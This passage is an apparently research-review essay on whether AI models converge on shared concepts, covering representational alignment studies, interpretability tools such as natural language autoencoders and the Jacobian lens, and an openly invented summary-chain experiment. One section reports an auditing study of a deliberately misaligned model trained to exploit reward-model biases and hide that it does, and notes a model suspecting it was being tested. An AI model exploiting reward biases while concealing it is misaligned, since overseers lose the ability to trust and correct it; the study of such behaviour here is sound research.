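The result in the first row would be almost impossible if each model arranged texts in its own way. For these models, it also eases the earlier worry that two minds could store the same information in forms that neither could translate. However, all of the models are designed to place similar texts close together, and both sets of training passages came from the same collection. Even the strong hypothesis that Jha and colleagues defend covers only models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. The poor results for medical records suggest that the translator relied partly on features of the texts it had learned from.

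### Agreement on categories but not on details

The evidence for agreement between vision and language models looked weaker after Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can appear more similar by chance. Representing each input with a longer list of numbers raises some similarity scores, even for unrelated models. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this by shuffling the pairings between inputs and measuring how much similarity remained. Afterwards, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but models still agreed significantly about which inputs were neighbours.

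Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement was coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and some may have little to do with the original picture because nothing closer is available. With 15 million pictures, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the researchers enlarged their collections in the same way, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

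When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of neighbours (150,000 out of 15 million), agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. Both kinds of model form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For example, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be another car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

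Part of the low agreement comes from poor captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. With the detailed captions, agreement itself also rose above 0.3 in the best pairings, though models of the same kind still reached about 0.5. These tests used 1,024 pictures, so they don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

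In one of their checks, which is unusually close to the proposed test, a language model summarised the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length. Agreement with the vision model fell, but the correlation with general knowledge was still 0.59. The summaries had evidently kept some of what the pictures showed. The pictures are a useful standard because the summariser never saw them. But the study used only one round of summarising, so we don't know how quickly the agreement would disappear over repeated rounds.

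Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models won't close the gap between vision and text models, because pictures and text contain different information. They tested more than 15,000 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", giving the vision models pictures of each concept. The right answer was among the top ten more than 75 per cent of the time for every text model and less than 45 per cent for every vision model. Some of these analogies were bound to favour text, since a few photographs can't show what makes France a country.

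These results suggest that summary chains should agree most once the summaries are only a few words long. Two models that share only broad categories could both reduce the story of Brask to "flood", even if they differed considerably in which other events they treated as similar. Longer summaries would therefore be a harder test of agreement.

### Shared data or a shared world?

All these models learned from records that people made, so their agreement may come from people's choices about what to record and how. Photographers choose subjects that interest people and frame them in familiar ways, and writers describe the same subjects in categories their readers already know. Wikipedia, web crawls and the standard photograph collections are different samples of the same human-made internet. If a vision model and a language model both distinguish cars from lorries, both may have learned that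 distinction from people. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect agreement on broad categories from overlapping internet data.

Adding more kinds of data wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed using their own theories and pointed at things they cared about. Even an ordinary camera mostly records the narrow band of light that human eyes can see.

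The models also have similar designs and training methods. Huh and colleagues argue that networks tend to find simple solutions, which pushes them towards the same representation. But a different kind of learner might not have this tendency. Agreement on basic features of images, such as edges, is weak evidence because detecting edges is close to the best way to encode small patches of an image, so models are likely to agree on it anyway. No similar reason favours one particular way to represent a dog.

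Physics gives another reason to doubt that all learners will develop the same concepts. Ray optics treats light as travelling in straight lines, which works well for most everyday purposes. But it predicts infinite brightness at a caustic, such as the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup. Physicists need concepts from outside ray optics to describe what happens there. Learners with data from different scales might likewise develop incompatible concepts. This would be a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts one shared representation, than for natural abstractions, which could differ from one scale to the next.

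The philosophy paper *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that representations from different kinds of data line up, but calls the further Platonic claim about reality unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so models can't converge on them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what a mental state represents. Suppose a pattern inside a model appears whenever the input concerns a flood or a film with a flood in it. The pattern might represent only floods, or it might represent either floods or films with floods in them. We can't tell which from correlations, because the pattern correlates perfectly with the second either way. Even if two models shared the pattern, we couldn't tell from similarity scores what either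 of them represents.

Defenders of convergence can reply that human data has its structure largely because the world does. Pictures of floods show water covering roads because floods cover roads, not because of a human convention. People have separate words for cars and lorries partly because the two differ in size, weight and use, and a learner that had to predict traffic would benefit from the same distinction. On this view, our records are an imperfect sample of the world, and models trained on them learn the world's structure along with our habits.

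A colour study in Huh and colleagues' paper supports this reply. A program that used only how often colours occurred together in photographs arranged them much as human perception does. Language models trained only on text produced a similar arrangement. The pattern in the photographs didn't come from writers' choice of colour words. Still, people took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes, so the result can't show what a creature with different eyes would learn.

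Other evidence for the reply has a similar weakness. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) emphasises that vision and language models agree despite learning from separate datasets, and that their shared distinctions match human judgements, but separate datasets can come from the same culture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that models learn useful expectations about images from text alone, but people who write about the world have usually seen it, so their text can carry visual information.

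Both explanations predict that current models will agree on broad categories, so this agreement doesn't favour either one. The two explanations are also compatible, since people could have passed on a structure that they found in the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on whether learners would still agree without that human contribution.

### Comparisons that could separate the two

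To find out, researchers would have to vary the world and the human sources separately. Each of these comparisons does so to some extent.

| Comparison | Expected result if agreement comes from the world | Expected result if it comes from human sources |
|---|---|---|
| A language model and a vision model that learned only from automatic cameras recording at random times | Agreement stays close to that for ordinary photographs | Agreement falls sharply |
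| Two models that learned about the same simulated world from groups with different vocabularies and interests | The models share concepts that neither group's vocabulary supplies | Each model mainly reflects its own group's categories |
| Two models that learned from the same writers' accounts of two different simulated worlds | The models differ where the worlds differ | The models remain similar despite the differences |
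| A model and an animal that has to predict the same events | They share distinctions that matter for prediction | They share little beyond what similar sensors would produce |

The first comparison is probably the most practical. It would remove the photographer's choice of moment, but somebody would still have to decide where to put the cameras. Radar or sonar would remove more of the human influence, but these sensors also record different information from ordinary photographs. If agreement fell, an experimenter would need to check how well two models agreed when both learned from radar, as Koepke and colleagues did for pictures and for text. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a lack of shared information for a lack of shared concepts.

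Simulated worlds give the experimenter more control, but a programmer who builds one out of objects called "bridge" and "river" has already put human concepts into it. To avoid this, the simulation would have to start from something lower-level, such as particles or cells, as in Wentworth's original proposal.

Human brains are of limited use for this purpose because they also contain what people have learned from other people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third view of the same reality, alongside images and text, but *Language, Not Code Abstraction* attributed the match between brains and language models to natural language. Animals that don't use language avoid this problem. A mouse, for example, still needs to predict where a cat will go. Mice can't summarise text, so the comparison would have to use their behaviour or brain activity.

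## Do summaries match what happens inside the model?

Even if people and models all kept the same content in their summaries, that would only show what they write when asked to summarise. A model might use quite different variables to predict how a story continues, so an experimenter also needs evidence from inside the model.

### Showing that a model uses a concept

The experimenter first has to decode the concept from the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Changing the concept in the activations must then change the model's behaviour as the experimenter predicted.

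In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found a representation of it in the model's middle layers. When they replaced this with the representation of "ant", the answer changed to "6".

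Activations can contain information that the model never uses, so decoding a concept from them doesn't show that the model uses it. A change in behaviour after altering an activation isn't enough evidence either, because a large enough disturbance to almost any activation will change the output. The spider result is convincing because the researchers knew in advance what the new answer should be.

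A model can also describe a process that it didn't use. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, cites earlier research on how language models add numbers. In that research, the models' accounts of their method had little to do with how they had reached the answer.

### Turning an activation into text and back

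A natural language autoencoder produces something like a summary of an activation, and researchers can score that text against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
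2. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation of it.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces its best guess at the activation, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

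$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to closer reconstructions. Neither can start as a plain copy of the target model, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the reconstructions explained only about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

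The prompt for those first summaries asked Opus for the features of a passage that a language model would need to predict the next words. One passage broke off partway through the name of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the last item in its summary was that the name had to be completed. Someone summarising the passage for a human reader would leave that out, although it may be the most important thing for the model at that moment.

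The score excludes one of the trivial programs that do well in a summary chain. A program that always returns "Something happened" is perfectly stable, but as a verbaliser it would score zero at best, because a reconstructor that receives the same text every time can do no better than predict the average activation.

Copying the source is harder to rule out, because the reconstructor could derive the activation from the original passage, and the explanations sometimes quote sentences from it. They can't copy all of it, because they are under 500 tokens long and the team trained on activations from longer passages.

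A good reconstruction doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the initial training on summaries, some verbalisers began to write garbled text while their scores kept rising. The final version writes readable English because of that training and a penalty that limits how far the verbaliser's word choices can drift. Its readability is therefore not evidence that human concepts are the natural way to compress an activation.

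The team also checked whether the readable explanations contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. Shortening them to two or three sentences or rewriting them to remove contradictions lowered the score substantially. Repeated summarising makes the same kinds of change, so the resulting summary may omit much of what a longer description of the model's state would include.

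### What the explanations get right and wrong

Some explanations describe content that affects the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line referred to a rabbit before the model had written any of the second.

They then edited this explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They added the difference to the model's real activation:

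$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}}{\|\hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

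Since the edited text contained "mouse", the change might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always chose an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

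The explanations can also reveal something that a summary of the input would miss. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations referred to that language long before the model used it. The team suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

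Many of the specific claims in the explanations are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. A high reconstruction score supports an explanation as a whole, but doesn't show that any one sentence is true.

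Explanations also omit things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The explanations mentioned this suspicion less often than a reader would find it in the model's own words, and omitted it even at tokens next to the relevant remark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method's practical value on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it did.

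An AI agent then had to discover that the model represented its own behaviour as exploiting these biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into a long list of features, didn't reliably help.

This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. When it referred to known biases, some of that information could have come from its own weights instead of the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

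The method also requires a lot of computation. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token is impractical in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Representations that a model can put into words

The method behind the spider experiment is cheaper and involves no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one token would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. They average the results over a thousand passages:

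$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix converts it into the format of the final layer. The model's output step then scores each token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many passages separates an activation's general tendency to make the model mention spiders from its effect in one sentence.

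The researchers tested swaps like the spider one on 50 questions, each with one unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether different computations use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representations of them may not match the directions the lens assigns to number words.

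An experiment with a Spanish passage shows the limits of these representations' influence. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations while it read each question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
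| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

Eight passages showed much the same pattern. The model evidently uses one representation of the text's language to report it and a different one to keep its own grammar Spanish. So even a correct summary, such as "the text is in Spanish", doesn't show which representation the model uses to write the next sentence.

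The question can determine whether the model represents a concept in a reportable form. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, it answered "46". Numbers now appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer to "65". Asking for a summary might similarly lead the model to put a concept into this form when it would otherwise have handled the information differently.

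### How much lies outside them

These verbalisable representations account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. Many of the features outside them concern syntax and other routine processing. To estimate what the remaining variance contributes, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest of these representations at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. Its summaries became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

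This is some of the best evidence for the proposed test, because it suggests that summarising depends on some of the same representations as reasoning. But translations and sonnets also got worse, so the model may need these representations for almost any demanding writing.

The verbalisable part of an activation accounts for little of its variance, which also makes the autoencoders' scores harder to interpret. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues identified the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations from several prompts that implied it. The verbalisable part of the resulting vector contained only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the verbalisable part fixed. An autoencoder could therefore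 explain 70 per cent of an activation's variance and, in principle, still miss the part that matters most for reasoning.

When the model reads a list of related words, something like abstraction happens internally on a small scale. After Sonnet 4.5 had read eight animal names, the lens gave mostly animal words, including many that weren't in the list. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the shared category rather than remembering dozens of separate animals. Dehaene and colleagues similarly argue that the roughly 25 concepts active at once overlap heavily and amount to far fewer distinct ideas. But the model could have learned the category "animal" from human writing.

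The lens is also biased towards human words, because it looks for representations that lead to particular tokens. It can't find a concept that no token expresses, and "blackmail" appears only as "black" because the model's vocabulary splits the word. The researchers developed a version for longer words and phrases, but someone has to choose the phrases in advance. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

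### Concepts without an ordinary word

If a model's concepts don't match existing words, researchers could add new ones. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, John Hewitt describes work with Robert Geirhos, Been Kim and Oyvind Tafjord in which they add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In an early experiment, each prompt asked for the kind of answer named by the new word, and every answer in the training data was one terse sentence. The new word came to represent whatever those answers had in common.

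The researchers then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which they took for a mistake. But when they requested a tiramisu recipe and asked for "a lack answer", the model gave little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't make the model as terse. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls these words machine-only synonyms, because they seem wrong to people but have the right effect on models.

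The same could happen in a summary chain. A word that survives many steps may affect the model in a way that a human reader wouldn't guess from its dictionary meaning. Hewitt uses a check he calls plug-in evaluation, which puts the model's own synonym or description back into a prompt to see whether it produces the same behaviour as the invented word. This tests the description by its effect on the model rather than by how sensible it sounds.

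Hewitt concludes that human languages in their present form can't adequately describe machine concepts. The "lack" result supports the weaker claim that the obvious English label can miss part of what a model has learned. A longer description, such as "a few bare words with no full sentences", might have worked just as well. People also chose the training examples, so the invented word represented a pattern they had put there.

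The French translations of the autoencoders' explanations are evidence that the information did not depend much on private meanings of particular English words, because translation should have destroyed any information that did. But the explanations still left 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be information that neither English nor French expresses easily.

### From a list of concepts to a world model

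A list of concepts, even one taken from a model's activations, isn't yet a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into an input, and $f$ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

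$$\varphi(w) = g(f(\alpha(w)))$$

In the Brask story, $w$ is what happened in the town, $\alpha$ is the journalist's work, and $f$ produces the activations as the model reads the article. The function $g$ might read from those activations whether the bridge is standing. It should give the same answer as $\varphi$, which describes the actual bridge directly.

The function $g$ has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the answer itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Researchers usually require a linear function or even a single artificial neuron. One network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked how positive the writer was, and Li and colleagues count this as a very limited world model. By this standard, the Jacobian lens provides better evidence than a natural language autoencoder, because the lens's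 central step is linear, whereas the autoencoder's verbaliser is an entire language model.

Accurate output alone doesn't satisfy the definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but few people would say it had a model of the game. Similarly, a language model might write perfect summaries of floods without having a simple internal representation of whether a bridge is standing.

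Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function of the input can recover the world model before they say the network learned it. This condition is strict because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts about geography and society. Finding those facts in a network's activations may therefore show only that they were easy to read from the data.

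Four invented sentences illustrate the condition:

| Bridge lost | Bridge standing |
|---|---|
| The flood broke the bridge but spared the school. | The flood broke the school but spared the bridge. |
| The flood spared the school but broke the bridge. | The flood spared the bridge but broke the school. |

Both columns contain the same words, each equally often in each position. A program that adds up a fixed score for each word in each position would therefore give both columns the same total, so it can't always score the lost bridge higher. If a linear function of the activations separates the columns, the network must have combined the words to work out what happened to the bridge.

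This would still show only that the model represents the bridge's present state. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out whether a network can simulate the effects of actions, so a model could meet their definition without representing what another flood would do to Brask.

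## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose a summary chain starts from the story of Brask and settles on the loss of the bridge. There are four main explanations:

- Redundancy: many parts of the described world carry information about the bridge, so the information outlasts the loss of any one part.
- Prior: the summariser expects a flood story to include a broken bridge, and each step brings the text closer to that expectation.
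- Instruction: the prompt asked for the main events, and the word limit left room for this one.
- Habit: human writers lead with the damage when they report a flood, and models trained on their writing do the same.

Of these explanations, only redundancy would directly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Several may be true at once, so an experiment would have to measure how much each contributes. They also overlap, since a model's prior, for example, comes partly from the habits of the people who wrote its training data. Priors and shared habits still make different predictions, because a shared habit makes many models agree, whereas a prior can be peculiar to one model.

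### Resampling handwritten digits

The critique in *Natural Abstractions* proposes an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The experiment extracts the abstract content of an image in two ways that should agree.

One way is to search for a minimal latent variable, the smallest variable $\Lambda$ that makes the pixels independent of one another. The experimenter trains a model of how probable each image is, then starts with $\Lambda$ as a complete copy of the image. A copy satisfies the independence condition but compresses nothing. Training then shrinks it by minimising

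$$H(\Lambda) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{784} I(X_i; X_{\neq i} \mid \Lambda)$$

where $X_i$ is one pixel, $X_{\neq i}$ is all the others, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for any dependence that $\Lambda$ fails to explain. The other way is to resample the image pixel by pixel and look at what remains after many rounds.

The critics' optimistic prediction was that both methods would keep the digit's identity and some of its style. A resampled six might change, but only into other sixes. Some style should survive because one half of a six gives clues to the handwriting in the other half. The critics also suggested a check using only images of the same digit. Since the digit would not vary, $\Lambda$ should contain only style.

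They offered the plan only as a starting point and had serious doubts about it. The trained model might assign high probability to images that don't look like digits, and resampling could drift towards them. The 784 penalty terms are hard to calculate. $\Lambda$ might also store the digit in a form that nobody can read, which would be hard to distinguish from not storing it at all.

They are also concerned that redrawing one variable at a time can preserve too much. If two variables are copies, redrawing one leaves its information in the other, and neighbouring pixels are often nearly copies. Redrawing several at once would help, but there is no principled way to choose how many.

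A similar problem had already appeared in text. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, resampled sentences using BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in hidden words. At each step they hid one token at random and had BERT sample a replacement given the rest of the sentence. Some chains returned exactly the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. In "Papua New Guinea", for instance, any two words almost guarantee the third. This redundancy comes only from how people write the name.

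To keep these chains from getting stuck, Yamakoshi and colleagues gave each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of erasing the sentence and starting again. The sentences from long chains resembled BERT's training text. Word frequency rankings in the two had a correlation of 0.75, although BERT slightly overused nouns and underused verbs. A short run of this procedure could therefore look like evidence for redundancy, even though a long run reveals the prior.

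### A simulated world with known facts

The textual experiment described from here on is an original construction. Nobody has run it, and all of its settings and results are invented.

Redrawing single words mostly tests grammar and spelling, so the experiment needs larger units. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a collection of human genomes. If we discard one genome and redraw it from the others, the new one matches them wherever they all agree. A mutation that 10 per cent of them carry appears in the new one about 10 per cent of the time. Independent reports of one event resemble these genomes more than neighbouring words do, so the experiment could redraw whole reports.

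A program simulates one day in a river valley, and observers at twenty places each write a sentence about it. The day has eight hidden states, such as whether it rained in the hills or whether the ferry is leaking. The program sets each state to true or false at random, with equal odds, so each carries one bit. Observers see only a state's traces, such as a high river at the mill, but each trace is enough to work out the state.

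| What varies | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The state leaves a trace at one place | It leaves traces at four places |
| Usefulness | It has no effect on tomorrow | It decides one of tomorrow's events |
| Expectedness | It has the value the model thinks unlikely | It has the value the model thinks likely |

Each day has two states for each of the four combinations of repetition and usefulness, which gives twenty traces and a report of about 240 words. The experimenter measures expectedness by asking the model to guess each state without a report, and uses only states for which the model gives one value a probability of at least 80 per cent. Rain leaves four traces in some worlds and one in others, so it has no consistent advantage as a subject. The sentences are in random order because news reports usually put the main event first.

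Repetition in a text may reflect the writer's choices rather than the world. To separate the two, the experiment includes days when a state leaves only one trace, which four sentences describe in different words. If redundancy in the world matters, four separate traces should survive repeated summarisation better than four descriptions of one trace.

The names of places and people must be unfamiliar, or the model might recall facts about them. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this on a large scale. The researchers used 161,000 linked facts to write two matching sets of documents, one with real names and the other with invented names of the right type. Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. But they deliberately kept common sense the same, so hospitals still have doctors. A model reading about a valley with invented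 names could therefore still guess that rain makes the river rise.

Half of the worlds in this experiment therefore reverse the ordinary rules, so that after rain in the hills the river falls, the ford dries out, the reservoir empties and muddy water becomes clear. Every prompt includes a short guide to the world's rules. The guide contains nothing about the particular day, so information about that day can reach a summary only through the previous text.

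A model might also do badly in a reversed world because it is confused. Liu had a similar problem with the text games and kept a game only if a reference model won at least eight times out of ten with the rules and at most twice out of ten without them. In this experiment, the experimenter would keep a world only if the model could work out at least 95 per cent of the hidden states from the full report. Without the report, the model can't do better than chance, because the states are set by coin tosses.

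### The comparisons

In the shrinking chain, the word limit falls from 120 to 60, 30 and 15. In the constant chain, it stays at 40 for twenty steps. The model also summarises the report directly at each length, and comparing these summaries with the chain's shows how much of the loss comes from working in steps (successive refinement concerns the same question for an ideal summariser). In a third chain, the model paraphrases the report for twenty steps without shortening it, so any facts that disappear are lost through rewriting alone.

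If a summary exceeds the limit, the program should reject it and ask for another. It must not cut off the end. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how cutting can mislead. GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary of one person's preferences, including a favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40 per cent of the way through to 93 per cent. The next rewrites were all too long, so the program cut off their endings, and the line disappeared. Anyone who looked only at the final summary might have concluded that the model treated the brand as unimportant.

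The model is asked either to summarise the report or to summarise it for someone who has to forecast tomorrow. Each instruction has two wordings, because any effect of the summary's purpose should remain when the wording changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* used this kind of check in a simulation of fake news. Removing an instruction to show confirmation bias reduced the number of believers with both the original and the reworded prompts.

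Liu's results suggest the length limit may matter more than the wording. In the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, raising the limit on its notes from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5. Asking it to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one raised the score only to 1.98. A higher limit may help less in the river valley, where the full report already contains everything the summariser needs.

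Each chain runs at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. With 800 days, four prompts, three temperatures and twenty steps, the constant chain alone takes 192,000 short summaries for each model.

Comparing existing models from different companies can't separate redundancy from habit, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. The experiment also needs small models trained from scratch on reports from simulated valleys. Two groups of simulated writers would describe the same valleys, but one group would always start with the weather and dwell on it, while the other would do the same with boats. Two models, each trained on a different group's reports, would then learn about the same valleys from writers with different habits.

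### The measurements

After each step, a separate reader model receives the summary and the guide, and marks each state with the value given in the summary, or as missing. A correct value may be the summariser's guess rather than information from the report, so the experimenter simulates the same day again with one state reversed and reruns the chain. If the summary gives the reversed state the same value both times, that value doesn't depend on the report.

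Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) describe a version of this test that takes less computation in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They keep the summary fixed, replace one fact in the source, and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair omitted a chosen fact. With the model Falcon-7B, the drop was larger for a summary that included the fact than for one that omitted it 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they replaced a different fact instead, the figure was 53 per cent.

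But the figure fell to 61 per cent after Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. Much of the score therefore reflected wording. Rerunning the chain is slower, but it shows directly whether the content changes.

The experiment needs a definition of a plateau that doesn't depend on wording. Wu and colleagues say that a text has reached a soft fixed point when two changes in a row are small enough, and they fit a curve that decays exponentially towards a floor to the average size of a change. The same approach would work for the information that summaries contain about the hidden states. The experimenter might call ten steps a plateau if they lose less than 0.02 bits per state in total and come after a much steeper loss.

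The experimenter compares summaries of different days with repeated summaries of the same day to test whether the chains have lost the information in their sources. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that when models were repeatedly trained on model output, the distance between five runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. It interprets this fall as convergence to a shared prior. In a summary chain, however, runs from the same report could stay close because they preserve its content.

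Using different starting points also helps show whether a chain has found a prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 a man's age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the prediction and asked again about a man of that age. They took the predictions after 12 rounds as GPT-4's prior. In similar chains, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the next hundred. Most of these chains ended with a coin that nearly always landed the same way.

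These priors resembled those found in people, although for coins the comparison was only by eye. The resemblance fits the habit explanation too, since GPT-4 learned from people's writing.

In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) point out that the coin result doesn't require a prior. A model could simply predict the proportion of heads it has just seen. Eventually all ten flips will land the same way, and the chain will never leave that result. A chain that starts with three heads out of ten will end at all heads 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's chains followed this pattern even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around one half wherever they started.

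If the final distribution depends on the starting point, the chain hasn't measured a prior. But chains can also reach the same ending from every starting point without measuring one. GPT-4o's chains always ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, and Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a belief that coins always land heads. Since a small quirk can determine where a chain ends, a common ending in the river valley would need to be compared with what the model writes when it is given no report.

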